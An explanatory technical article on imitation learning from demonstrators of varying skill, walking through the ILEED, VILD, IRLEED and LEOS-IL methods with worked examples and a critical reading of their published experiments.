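# Estimating each demonstrator's skill while learning from many demonstrators

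## Several demonstrators, one task and unknown skill

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task from recordings of demonstrators, who are usually people and sometimes programs. Most methods assume that every demonstrator is an expert, but this is seldom true of large collections. The robot data set RoboTurk drew on 54 people, and *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) used a database of about ten million chess games by players rated from 1,000 to 2,000. A collection may identify who made each recording without including any measure of that person's skill. One family of methods therefore estimates each demonstrator's skill from the recordings themselves, while also learning the best way to do the task.

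### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard or the joint angles of a robot arm. An action is what the demonstrator does in that state, and it influences which state comes next. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A reward is a number that scores an action in a state. The optimal policy yields the most total reward over the whole trajectory, which may require accepting a low reward now to get a higher one later. In imitation learning, the learner is never given the reward.

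Behavioural cloning ignores the reward and treats the recordings as ordinary supervised learning, in which the program learns to predict the demonstrated action from the state. The method is simple, but its errors are known to compound, as Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) recall in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. A small mistake takes the program into a state that is rare in the recordings, where its next prediction is worse.

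Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from the demonstrations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains the observed behaviour, and cautions that it may differ from the true reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so the learner needs another rule for choosing among rewards. The learner can then use the chosen reward to train a policy by trial and error, including in states that no demonstrator visited.

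### What pooling does

Suppose three people contribute equally many recordings of the same state. One takes the right action 95% of the time and the other two take it 50% of the time. A cloning program that ignores who made each recording fits the average, (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.65, so the cloned policy takes the right action 65% of the time. If the task needs ten such choices in a row and any mistake causes failure, the best demonstrator succeeds in about 60% of attempts and the clone in about 1.3%. More recordings in the same proportions do not help, since they only make the estimate of 65% more precise. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) shows more generally that ordinary imitation learning fits an average over the demonstrators, weighted by how much each one contributes.

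The clone could always take its most frequent action. That works here, and with enough data it works whenever the weaker demonstrators err purely at random, because random errors spread evenly over the actions and don't change their ranking. It fails when the mistakes concentrate on one wrong action. If the two weaker people take the right action only 20% of the time and otherwise take the same wrong one, the pooled share of the right action is 45%, and the clone takes the wrong action.

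Cloning also fails when the best policy mixes several actions. Beliaev and colleagues give a small example with two demonstrators and three actions. In one state, the best policy takes the three actions with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%. One demonstrator follows this policy exactly, while the other takes the first action only 40% of the time. Cloning gives the first action a probability of 60%. A model with a separate skill for each demonstrator gives the correct 80% and assigns the recordings a higher likelihood.

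Throwing out the weak demonstrators does not easily solve this, because it requires knowing who they are and it wastes data. Beliaev and colleagues reprint results from Robomimic, a study in which six people steered a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. The organisers sorted them by proficiency into three pairs, with 100 demonstrations from each pair. A recurrent form of behavioural cloning succeeded 66% of the time when trained on the best pair alone and 78% when trained on all six people. The weaker operators' demonstrations were clearly useful, even for a method that could not distinguish them from the others.

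### The general model

The models in this family have a common skeleton. Each demonstrator i comes with a set of recordings D_i, labelled with that person's identity. All demonstrators share one unknown θ, which describes either a policy or a reward. Each has a hidden skill κ_i: how closely that person's actions follow the shared policy or reward. An error model turns the two into a probability for every action, P(a | s, θ, κ_i). The learner then looks for the values of θ and of all the skills that make the recorded actions most probable together, by maximising the joint log-likelihood

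log L(θ, κ_1, …, κ_m) = Σ_i Σ_(s,a) in D_i log P(a | s, θ, κ_i).

The probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to the next multiply the likelihood too, but they add only a constant here.

The estimates of skill and policy inform each other. When a demonstrator with a high κ_i departs from the shared policy, the likelihood falls sharply. If this happens often, the easiest way to improve the fit is to lower κ_i, after which the same departures have little effect on θ. Some systems update all the parameters together by gradient steps, while others alternate between skill and policy. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) draw the starting skills at random between 0.1 and 0.9. They then alternate between fitting a model that scores each action, with the skills held fixed, and re-estimating each skill as the share of that person's actions that score above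 0.5.

Maximising this likelihood may not recover the true θ. Beliaev and colleagues prove that, for a shared policy, the true θ is a maximiser if the error model is correct, and Beliaev and Pedarsani prove the same for a shared reward, but neither proof shows that it is the only one. Suppose a demonstrator in a state with two actions chooses the first 80% of the time. The best policy might always choose that action, with the demonstrator following the policy 60% of the time and otherwise tossing a coin (0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8). Or the best policy might choose it 80% of the time, with the demonstrator following the policy perfectly. The recordings from that state fit both explanations equally well. Under this error model, however, switching between such explanations multiplies every demonstrator's skill in that state by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same even when their absolute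 skill can't be determined.

### How agreement reveals skill

A learner can grade people without an answer key. Suppose three drivers, Ana, Ben and Cy, each pass the same long series of junctions. At every junction either left or right is correct, but the learner isn't told which. Ana is right 95% of the time, Ben 70% and Cy 60%, and their mistakes are independent.

Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 68% of cases. Ana and Cy agree in 59%, and Ben and Cy in 54%. The learner can measure only these three rates, but Ana already stands out because Ben and Cy each agree more often with Ana than with each other.

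The drivers' exact skills can be calculated from how often they agree. A driver who is right with probability p has m = 2p − 1, which is zero for someone who guesses at random and one for someone who is always right. For any pair, twice the agreement rate minus one equals the product of their two values of m. The products are 0.36 for Ana and Ben, 0.18 for Ana and Cy, and 0.08 for Ben and Cy. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the product for Ben and Cy gives m² = 0.81 for Ana, so m = 0.9 and p = 0.95. The joint likelihood combines the same kind of information over many states and actions at once.

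The square root also has a negative solution, in which Ana is right 5% of the time, Ben 30% and Cy 40%, and the agreement rates are exactly the same. Choosing between the two solutions requires outside information. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to judge a few recorded actions (they say one is enough) and use the answer only to decide which of two kinds of behaviour is the good one.

Agreement also can't show which driver, if any, is skilled when two of the three choose by coin toss, since every product is then zero. If the drivers return to the same junction many times and their mistakes are random, consistency can help, because the driver who keeps turning the same way is probably the one who knows the road.

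### Three assumptions

Estimating skill this way requires a record of who gave each demonstration. If two people share one account, the learner estimates a single skill level that fits neither of them. Beliaev and colleagues also assume that each demonstrator's behaviour doesn't change, so a novice who improves over a month of recording gets one estimate for the whole month.

The demonstrators must also share the same goal. Tangkaratt and colleagues distinguish data in which equally good experts act in different styles from data in which quality varies, and their method addresses the second kind. Style and skill can be hard to separate. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) measures expertise against the person's own objective. By that standard, a driver who prefers the coast road and drives it flawlessly is an expert,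 but a model with one shared reward for speed would treat choosing a slower road as a mistake. Beliaev and Pedarsani's system, IRLEED, relaxes the assumption of a common goal by allowing each demonstrator a personal deviation from the shared reward.

Finally, mistakes must follow the error model, which differs between the published systems. In ILEED, the system of Beliaev and colleagues, an unskilled person acts at random. In VILD, the person intends the right action but executes a corrupted version of it. In IRLEED, people choose better actions more often than worse ones, and how much more often depends on their skill. In LEOS-IL, the system of Pan and colleagues, everyone draws some of their behaviour from a common bad policy. The assumption that mistakes follow the error model is probably the one most open to doubt, because real mistakes are often habits. If Ben and Cy had learned from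 the same bad teacher, they would agree with each other, and the learner could mistake Ana for the novice.

### From annotators to demonstrators

The idea came from research on how people label things, before it was used in imitation learning. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) estimated the error rates of several observers from patient records, without access to the true answers. It used expectation–maximisation, which alternates between guessing the hidden answers and re-estimating the error rates. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) added the difficulty of each item. In its model, the probability of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the labeller's skill and β the easiness of the picture. On 160 photographs of smiles, labelled by 20 online workers, the model matched expert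 judgement in 78% of cases, against 72% for a majority vote. It handled the mirror-image problem by initially assuming that most labellers are right more often than wrong. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) gave each annotator several abilities and a bias, since one person may be good at telling ducks from geese and another at telling ducks from grebes. Beliaev and colleagues took their description of skill from that model.

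Skill is harder to estimate from demonstrations than from labels. A researcher can show ten people the same photograph and count how often their labels agree, but ten demonstrators may never reach the same state. The learner therefore has to generalize from one state to similar ones, and it can overestimate the skill of a driver who had an easy route.

Actions also change what comes later. A novice's early mistake leads to states that experts seldom reach, and the only demonstrations from those states may come from novices. Tangkaratt and colleagues considered applying an annotator model directly to actions, but a policy fitted that way suffers from compounding errors, so they learn a reward instead.

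Demonstrators may also disagree without either being wrong, because several actions may be right. Two perfect demonstrators who choose at random between two equally good actions agree only half the time. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues make a related criticism of earlier methods of rating expertise, arguing that a method that recognises only one expert way of doing a task can mark people with a different strategy as novices.

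### A warning about β

Many papers on inverse reinforcement learning describe skill with a Boltzmann choice rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q). Q is the action's value, the total reward expected after taking it. A high β means high skill. With two actions worth 1 and 0, for example, β = 3 gives the better one a probability of 95%. Beliaev and Pedarsani use β in this sense, as a rationality coefficient.

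Carreno-Medrano and colleagues divide by β instead, so their β is a temperature, and the same β = 3 gives the better action a probability of only 58%. In their model, a β near zero describes an expert, and a very large β describes someone who acts at random. In the simulations of Beliaev and colleagues, β is the probability that a demonstrator acts well, and for Whitehill and colleagues it is a property of the picture rather than the person. In what follows, β is the multiplier and 1/β is the temperature.

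## Skill as the share of actions that follow the shared policy

In ILEED, Beliaev and colleagues model a weak demonstrator as someone who sometimes follows the shared policy and otherwise acts at random. Their model also allows each demonstrator's skill to vary from state to state, but they held it constant in three of their four experiments because letting it vary did not improve the results.

### The mixture model and its loss

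Suppose a state s offers |A| possible actions. With constant skill, the probability that demonstrator i takes action a is

P(a | s, i) = ρ_i π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/|A|.

In this model, demonstrator i draws each action from the shared policy π with probability ρ_i, the mixture weight, and otherwise picks one of the |A| actions uniformly at random. A demonstrator with ρ_i = 1 always follows the shared policy, and one with ρ_i = 0 always acts at random.

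When the mixture weight ρ is below 1, a person's accuracy is higher than ρ, because a random pick is sometimes right. If there are four actions and only one is correct, a person with ρ = 0.2 takes the correct one 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 40% of the time, and a person with ρ = 0 takes it 25% of the time. Nobody can do worse than chance in this model. This rules out the mirror-image solution of the junction example, but it also means the model cannot describe a person who reliably takes the wrong action.

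The learner fits the policy and the skills together by minimising the negative log-likelihood

L(θ, ρ_1, …, ρ_m) = −(1/|D|) Σ_i Σ_(s,a) in D_i log[ρ_i π_θ(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/|A|],

where |D| is the total number of recorded actions. A neural network with parameters θ computes π_θ, and each demonstrator adds one more adjustable number. Training is ordinary gradient descent: the learner calculates how the loss changes with every parameter, moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In their grid-world experiments Beliaev and colleagues took 2,000 such steps, with a step size ten times larger for the skills than for the policy. The learner never tries out the policy during training.

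If every ρ_i equals 1, the model treats every recorded action as coming from the shared policy, and the loss reduces to the average of −log π_θ(a|s), which is the behavioural cloning loss. Beliaev and colleagues prove that, if the error model is correct, the lowest possible ILEED loss is lower than the lowest possible cloning loss unless all the demonstrators behave identically. If they do, cloning can fit their actions equally well, including the random ones.

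### Weighting the data without labels

The learner never finds out which actions were random, but it can estimate the chance for each one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a recorded action came from the shared policy is

w = ρ_i π(a|s) / [ρ_i π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/|A|].

Suppose a state has four actions, two demonstrators have ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, and the current estimate of the shared policy gives one action a probability of 0.7. For the demonstrator with ρ = 0.9, the shared policy produces this action with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and the random part produces it with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, so w = 0.63/0.655 ≈ 0.96. The other values are calculated in the same way.

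| | Action with π(a) = 0.7 | Action with π(a) = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator with ρ = 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Demonstrator with ρ = 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

These numbers are also the weights on the recordings in training. The gradient of log P(a | s, i) with respect to θ is w times the gradient of log π_θ(a|s). Cloning uses the same gradient with a weight of 1 for every action, so each gradient step on the policy in ILEED is a cloning step on reweighted data. The weights change at every step as the estimates of policy and skill change.

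The right-hand column matters most. An unusual action by the skilled person keeps a weight of 0.78, so the shared policy can still learn something new from it, while the same action by the weak person gets almost no weight. Some of the weak person's data still contribute, since actions that agree with the shared policy keep a weight of 0.41.

The derivative of log P(a | s, i) with respect to person i's skill, ρ_i, is (π(a|s) − 1/|A|)/P(a | s, i), which is positive whenever the recorded action is more likely under the shared policy than by chance. With four actions, chance is 0.25, so an action with π(a) = 0.7 raises the estimate of that person's skill and an action with π(a) = 0.1 lowers it. For any estimate strictly between 0 and 1, the two effects balance when ρ_i equals the average of w over all of that person's actions, so skill in this model is the estimated share of a person's actions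 that came from the shared policy.

Suppose the shared policy takes the four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and each of the two people contributes 100 recordings of the same state. On average, the skilled person takes the first action 65.5 times and each of the others 11.5 times, while the weak person takes the first action 34 times and each of the others 22 times. Cloning the pooled recordings gives the first action a probability of about 50%. With the weights above, the first action counts 65.5 × 0.96 + 34 × 0.41 = 77 times and each of the others 11.5 × 0.78 + 22 × 0.09 = 11 times, which gives the correct probability of 77/110 = 70%. The 200 recordings count as 110, of which 90 come from the skilled person and 20 from the weak one.

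This calculation started from the correct policy and skills, but a real run starts from random values, and a bad start can reinforce itself. If the early policy favours a wrong action, the people who often take that action get higher skill estimates, which then give their recordings more weight.

### Continuous actions

A robot's action is a list of numbers, such as how far to move the arm in each direction, so there is no finite set of actions to pick from at random. For such tasks, ILEED represents the shared policy as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves Σ_j α_j N(a; μ_j(s), σ_j(s)). Each curve can stand for a different good way to act in the state. A demonstrator's policy has the same centres μ_j and weights α_j, but the spread of each curve becomes σ_j/ρ_i. Beliaev and colleagues describe this as dividing the variance by ρ, so for a person with ρ = 0.25, each curve has four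 times the variance it has in the shared policy and twice the standard deviation. Setting ρ = 1 for everyone gives cloning again.

Here ρ measures steadiness rather than a share of actions. The model assumes that a weak operator aims at the right place and scatters around it, so it doesn't fit a person who always overshoots by the same amount. With a single bell curve, the best estimate of its centre in a given state is the average of the recorded actions, each weighted by its demonstrator's ρ. A person with ρ = 0.9 counts 4.5 times as much as one with ρ = 0.2, whatever the action. A wild movement by the weak operator therefore gets the same weight as a sensible one and pulls the centre in proportion to its distance, whereas the discrete model would nearly ignore it.

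### Ten demonstrators in a grid world

Beliaev and colleagues first tested ILEED on MiniGrid, a set of small simulated worlds made of square cells. In Empty, the program only has to reach a green square. In Lava, it must pass through a narrow gap, and touching the lava ends the attempt with no reward. In Obstacles, a collision ends the attempt with a large penalty. In Unlock, the program must fetch a key and open a door. Success earns a reward of 1, minus a small amount for each step.

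For each world, they trained a shared policy by reinforcement learning. They then created ten artificial demonstrators by mixing this policy with random actions according to the discrete model, so the data fit ILEED's assumptions exactly. They did this for four populations: one demonstrator with a skill of 0.99 and nine with 0.01; five with 0.99 and five with 0.01; ten with 0.99; and ten with skills spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95. Cloning and ILEED used the same small network and the same number of restarts, and the table gives their average rewards over 20 trials.

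| Population | Empty: cloning / ILEED | Lava: cloning / ILEED | Obstacles: cloning / ILEED | Unlock: cloning / ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled, nine random | 0.81 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.18 / 0.91 | 0.15 / 0.57 |
| Five skilled, five random | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.66 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.81 |
| Ten skilled | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.49 / 0.79 |
| Even spread | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.78 |

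ILEED scores higher in eight of the 16 comparisons, ties in seven and scores 0.01 lower in one. The third method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy by trial and error until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. GAIL mostly did badly in the three harder worlds, but it was run only once per setting because its loss can't be used to choose the best of several runs.

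The ties in Lava show that cloning can do much better than the demonstrators it learns from. In the first population, the average demonstrator follows the pre-trained policy about 11% of the time, and at a skill of 0.1 that policy earns only 0.05 in Lava, yet the clone earned 0.95. Presumably the clone took its most probable action at every step, which cancels purely random errors without any model of skill.

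The Obstacles result for the third population is puzzling. ILEED scores 0.94 and cloning 0.63, even though all ten demonstrators have a skill of 0.99, so there are no differences in skill to exploit. The remaining 1% of random actions can't explain the gap either. The pre-trained policy scores 0.95 by itself and 0.94 when it acts at random 10% of the time, so a clone that copied these demonstrators faithfully, errors included, would have scored about 0.95. Cloning even did better on the evenly spread population, whose average skill is only 0.5. The proof about the two losses also implies that ILEED should have no advantage in the third population, because demonstrators with the same skill behave identically.

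Pooling good and bad demonstrators did not cause cloning's problem in that population. A likely cause is the network, which had only four neurons in its hidden layer and may have been too small to reproduce the pre-trained policy in every state. Cloning's loss grows without limit as the policy's probability of a recorded action approaches zero, which forces a small network to compromise between states it can't separate. In ILEED the loss on each action is bounded. For example, with ρ = 0.9 and four actions, P(a | s, i) never falls below 0.025, however improbable the action is under π. The network can therefore fit a few difficult states badly and the others well, while a lower ρ accounts for the misfit.

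This explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, the fitted skills in this population should be below 0.99, and a version of ILEED with one ρ for all ten demonstrators should keep most of the gain. Beliaev and colleagues report neither result for these populations.

The change between populations is better evidence for skill estimation. When nine of the ten skilled demonstrators in Obstacles become random, cloning drops from 0.63 to 0.18 and ILEED only from 0.94 to 0.91. In Unlock, cloning drops from 0.49 to 0.15 and ILEED from 0.79 to 0.57. Poor fitting already affects cloning before the change, so it can't explain all of cloning's larger drop, which is roughly what one would expect if ILEED were discounting the random demonstrators. The tables give no spread between trials, so it's hard to know how precise these differences are.

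### Choosing among restarts

Because a bad start can reinforce itself, Beliaev and colleagues trained ILEED several times from different random starting values and kept the run with the highest likelihood. This makes sense only if runs with higher likelihood tend to produce better policies. To test this, they ran an experiment 100 times, each time collecting 1,000 new state–action pairs from ten demonstrators who acted at random between 0% and 50% of the time. They counted how often the chosen policy beat the average demonstrator and how often it beat the best one.

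| World | Beats the average: 1 / 5 / 20 restarts | Beats the best: 1 / 5 / 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 94% / 100% / 100% | 82% / 100% / 100% |
| Lava | 79% / 99% / 100% | 63% / 87% / 95% |
| Obstacles | 37% / 77% / 84% | 11% / 31% / 29% |
| Unlock | 25% / 48% / 59% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

Restarts help. In Obstacles, a single run beats the average demonstrator less than half the time, while the best of 20 runs does so 84% of the time. Most of the benefit comes from the first five runs, after which the chance of beating the best demonstrator stops rising. The likelihood seems useful for ruling out failed runs but less useful for picking the best of the successful ones.

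The zeros in Unlock are less bad than they look, because a little random movement improves the pre-trained policy there. The policy has no memory and gets stuck in certain states, and random actions free it. It scores 0.87 on its own and 0.90 when it acts at random 10% of the time. The best of ten demonstrators will often have about that much noise, so a learner that recovered the shared policy perfectly would still tend to score below the best demonstrator. Obstacles also leaves little room for improvement, since a demonstrator with a skill of 0.9 already scores within 0.01 of the pre-trained policy.

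Twenty restarts take little compute with four neurons and small data sets. For a large robot policy, they would multiply the already considerable training compute by 20, and Beliaev and colleagues used no restarts in their robot experiment.

### Six people and a robot arm

The robot experiment used Square, Robomimic's nut-and-rod task, whose three pairs of operators are labelled worse, okay and better. It compared ILEED with BC-RNN, Robomimic's recurrent form of cloning, whose network carries memory from one step to the next. Beliaev and colleagues built ILEED by adding a learned scale to the variance in the same network, so the two methods are nearly identical apart from the skill parameters. Results are average success rates over three trials, in percent, with standard deviations.

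| Operators in the data | BC-RNN | ILEED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse pair | 39.3 ± 3.8 | 46.7 ± 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay pair | 45.3 ± 2.5 | 53.3 ± 2.5 | 8.0 |
| Better pair | 66.0 ± 2.8 | 72.7 ± 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 ± 0.9 | 59.3 ± 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 ± 6.2 | 77.3 ± 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 ± 2.8 | 77.3 ± 0.9 | 3.3 |
| All six | 78.0 ± 4.3 | 78.0 ± 1.6 | 0.0 |
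| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | 4.8 |

ILEED is ahead on average and never behind. It also beats IRIS, an offline learning method that receives rewards and averages 50.0. The gains are largest when both operators come from the same level of proficiency, shrink by about half when the data contain two levels, and disappear with all six operators, who span all three levels. This is odd, because if the gains came from telling good operators from bad ones, they should be largest when the data mix all three levels.

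One possible reason is the amount of data, which rises from 100 to 200 to 300 demonstrations as the pairs combine. The adjustable variance may make training more forgiving, which would matter most when demonstrations are scarce. Two operators the organisers placed in the same pair may also differ more than their label suggests. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the amount of data and the mix of skill change together.

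The results in the table are also less reliable than they look. Each setting had only three trials, and several of the differences are no larger than the standard deviations. The seven data sets reuse the same 300 demonstrations, so the six wins are not independent evidence. Beliaev and colleagues also reprinted the BC-RNN figures instead of rerunning that method alongside their own.

Beliaev and colleagues report in their abstract that ILEED outperforms competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which appear to be the 16 MiniGrid settings plus these seven. At the precision of the published tables, ILEED beats every competitor in 13 of the 23, ties with the best competitor in eight and loses in two, so the figure of 21 seems to count ties as wins.

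### Later papers that reran ILEED

At least two later papers used ILEED as a baseline to show that a newer system does better. Beliaev and Pedarsani, whose paper has the same first author as the ILEED paper, tested ILEED in simulated control tasks and two Atari games. In the control tasks they compared it with IQ-Learn, a form of inverse reinforcement learning that treats all demonstrations alike. Each data set came from three artificial demonstrators, and each result is an average over 30 runs, given as a fraction of the best demonstrator's return.

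In Lunar Lander, where a program steers a spacecraft to the ground, ILEED scored 1.06 and IQ-Learn 1.05 when the demonstrators chose actions noisily but valued the right things. ILEED had almost no advantage here, even though this setting is the closest to its assumptions. When the demonstrators also had biased rewards, ILEED fell to 0.84 and IQ-Learn to 0.81. With biased rewards and no noise, ILEED scored 0.85 and IQ-Learn 0.99. ILEED did much better in Cartpole, a simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, where it scored 1.38 against IQ-Learn's 0.96 with noisy and biased demonstrators.

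The Atari results are mixed too. When the data combined a trained program's games with human games, ILEED scored 802 in Space Invaders against 755 for IQ-Learn, but 5,511 in Qbert against 8,182. Without the human games, ILEED scored 783 in Space Invaders and 5,926 in Qbert, so adding them helped slightly in the first game and hurt in the second. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and sampling rate, which is a different problem from low skill.

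These results do not isolate the value of estimating skill, because Beliaev and Pedarsani did not include plain cloning, and IQ-Learn differs from ILEED in much more than how it treats demonstrators. Their version of ILEED also may not have used the uniform mixture. They say they initialized its skill parameters at the inverse temperature from the IQ-Learn code, which suggests that their version modeled skill with a Boltzmann rule.

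Pan and colleagues compared ILEED with plain cloning on four simulated bodies that learn to move: Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. Each of six demonstrators provided 5,000 state–action pairs. The good actions came from a fully trained policy and the bad ones from an early stage of the same training, so the mistakes were systematic. The demonstrators' skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the general test and from 0.05 to 0.15 in the low-skill test. For both methods, they ran ten restarts for each of five random seeds and made the final choice by likelihood.

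ILEED performed about as well as cloning. Its average return was higher in five of the eight comparisons and lower in three, and the gap was larger than both standard deviations only in the low-skill Walker2d test (605 against 437). In the general test in Ant, ILEED had a return of 1,428 and cloning 1,342. Both were close to the weak policy's 1,266 and far below the strong policy's 6,766, although half of the data came from the strong policy. LEOS-IL reached 6,085, but it also trained in the simulator and used a few expert judgements, so its lead over ILEED doesn't measure the effect of the skill model alone.

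These runs also raise doubts about whether a higher likelihood means a better policy. In the general Swimmer test, ILEED's average return reached 345 at its best during training, slightly above the strong policy's 340, but averaged only 17 over the last five checkpoints. Cloning fell similarly, from 329 to 21. Training produced good policies and then worse ones, presumably while the likelihood of the recordings kept improving.

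Pan and colleagues give several possible reasons for ILEED's weak results, including uneven coverage of the states and unstable joint training. The error model alone could also cause problems. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are only two actions and that the strong and weak policies always disagree. In the low-skill test, demonstrators with true skills of 0.15 and 0.05 then take the weak action 85% and 95% of the time, respectively. ILEED can fit this perfectly by treating the weak policy as the shared one, with ρ = 0.7 for the first demonstrator (0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85) and ρ = 0.9 for the second. The least skilled demonstrator then gets the highest estimate. In the general test, the six true skills lie symmetrically around 0.5, so under the same simplification, treating either policy as the shared one fits the data equally well, and choosing the restart with the highest likelihood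 can't distinguish between them.

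## Skill that varies from state to state

A single skill value per demonstrator poorly describes people who are good at different parts of a task. Beliaev and colleagues give the example of one person who is good at washing dishes and another who is good at vacuuming. Suppose the first follows the shared policy always at the sink but only 10% of the time with the vacuum cleaner, the second does the reverse, and each spends half their time on each job. The constant-skill model then gives both people ρ = 0.55. It weights an action at the sink the same whichever of them took it, so knowing who made each recording no longer helps.

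### Embeddings for states and people

The full version of ILEED makes skill depend on the state as well as the person. A neural network f turns each state into a list of d numbers, called its embedding, which describes how much each of d abilities matters there. Each demonstrator i has a vector ω_i of the same length, which describes how good that person is at each ability. The skill of demonstrator i in state s is

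ρ_i(s) = σ(⟨f(s), ω_i⟩), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The inner product ⟨f(s), ω_i⟩ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the products. The sigmoid function σ turns this sum into a skill between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero gives 0.5. This skill replaces the constant ρ_i in the error model. Gradient descent adjusts the policy, the network f and the vectors ω_i together.

If there are two abilities, dishwashing might have the embedding (1, 0) and vacuuming (0, 1). A person with ω = (5, −2.2) then has a skill of 0.99 at dishwashing and 0.10 at vacuuming. The learner needs only d numbers per person, and it can estimate a person's skill in a state they never visited if f gives that state an embedding similar to those of states the person did visit.

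The abilities have no names and may not match anything a person would recognise. Rotating all the vectors by the same angle leaves every inner product unchanged, so the recordings can't determine what each entry means. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another. In a state with the embedding (1, 1), the person above has an inner product of 2.8 and a skill of 0.94, despite being hopeless at one of the two abilities. That skill value is wrong for a job that fails unless both parts go well, which the model would need another dimension to describe.

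### Learning f by predicting the next state

The likelihood of the recorded actions can train f, but Beliaev and colleagues add a second, auxiliary loss, adapted from a method called DeepMDP. Another network, g, takes the embedding of the current state and the recorded action and predicts the embedding of the next state s′. The auxiliary loss is the average of

D(g(f(s), a), f(s′)),

where D is a distance that grows with the square of small errors and in proportion to large ones. The learner minimises this together with the negative log-likelihood. For this it needs only consecutive states from the recordings. The hope is that states with similar consequences end up with similar embeddings, which would let skill estimates carry over between them.

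If f gives every state the same embedding, g can predict the next embedding perfectly, which minimizes this loss but makes each demonstrator's skill the same in every state again. Only the likelihood prevents this. The auxiliary loss may also pull together states that lead to similar outcomes but require different abilities. In the experiments with ten demonstrators in a grid world, results were nearly identical with and without the auxiliary loss.

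### Three states and two demonstrators

Beliaev and colleagues illustrate the model with a small example, whose first state appeared in the discussion of pooling. The table gives the probabilities of three actions.

| State embedding | Best policy | Demonstrator 1 | Demonstrator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
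| (0, 1) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |

ILEED can describe the first demonstrator with ω = (50, −1.79) and the second with (−1.79, 50). For the first demonstrator, the inner products in the three states are 50, 48.21 and −1.79. The first two give a skill of almost 1, and the third gives 1/(1 + e^1.79) ≈ 0.14. In the third state, the first demonstrator takes the third action with probability 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86/3 ≈ 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.14 × 0.1 + 0.86/3 ≈ 0.3, as in the table.

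Cloning also averages the two demonstrators in the third state, and gets action probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Its average log-likelihood per action is −0.865, compared with −0.807 for ILEED. A constant skill for each demonstrator does no better than cloning here, because neither ever takes the first action in the middle state, and any skill below 1 would give that action some probability. The loss of likelihood there would outweigh the gain in the other states, so the best constant estimate is 1 for both demonstrators, which is the same as cloning.

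The middle state also resolves the ambiguity between policy and skill noted earlier. Judging from the third state alone, the best policy there might equally well be to always take the third action, with the demonstrators having skills of 0.1 and 0.7 instead of one seventh and 1. But the middle embedding is the sum of the other two, so each person's inner product in the middle state must be the sum of their inner products in the other states. The second demonstrator never takes the first action in the middle state, so this sum must be very large for that person. The large value can't come from the first state, because the second demonstrator's skill there is at most one seventh of the first's. It must therefore come from the third state, which means the second demonstrator's skill there is practically 1 and that person's behaviour is the best policy.

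Beliaev and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the learner knows f and the embeddings are intertwined in the right way, only the true policy maximises the likelihood. The condition on the embeddings becomes easier to meet as the number of demonstrators grows. In practice, the learner also has to estimate f. With two demonstrators and two abilities, a flexible enough network can produce any table of skills, so the rival explanation fits as well as the true one.

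### Three specialists in three rooms

Beliaev and colleagues found that state-dependent skill helped in only one experiment, which used three of the MiniGrid worlds, Unlock, Lava and Empty, as successive rooms. Each of three artificial demonstrators specialized in one room, where it always followed the pre-trained policy. In the other two rooms, it followed that policy only some of the time and otherwise acted at random. During recording, a demonstrator that failed in one room still moved on to the next. They collected 10,000 state–action pairs from the three demonstrators and scored each policy by its average reward over the rooms. They report averages and standard deviations over 100 trials.

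| Good actions outside own room | Average demonstrator | Best demonstrator | ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 ± 0.04 | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.67 ± 0.04 | 0.76 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
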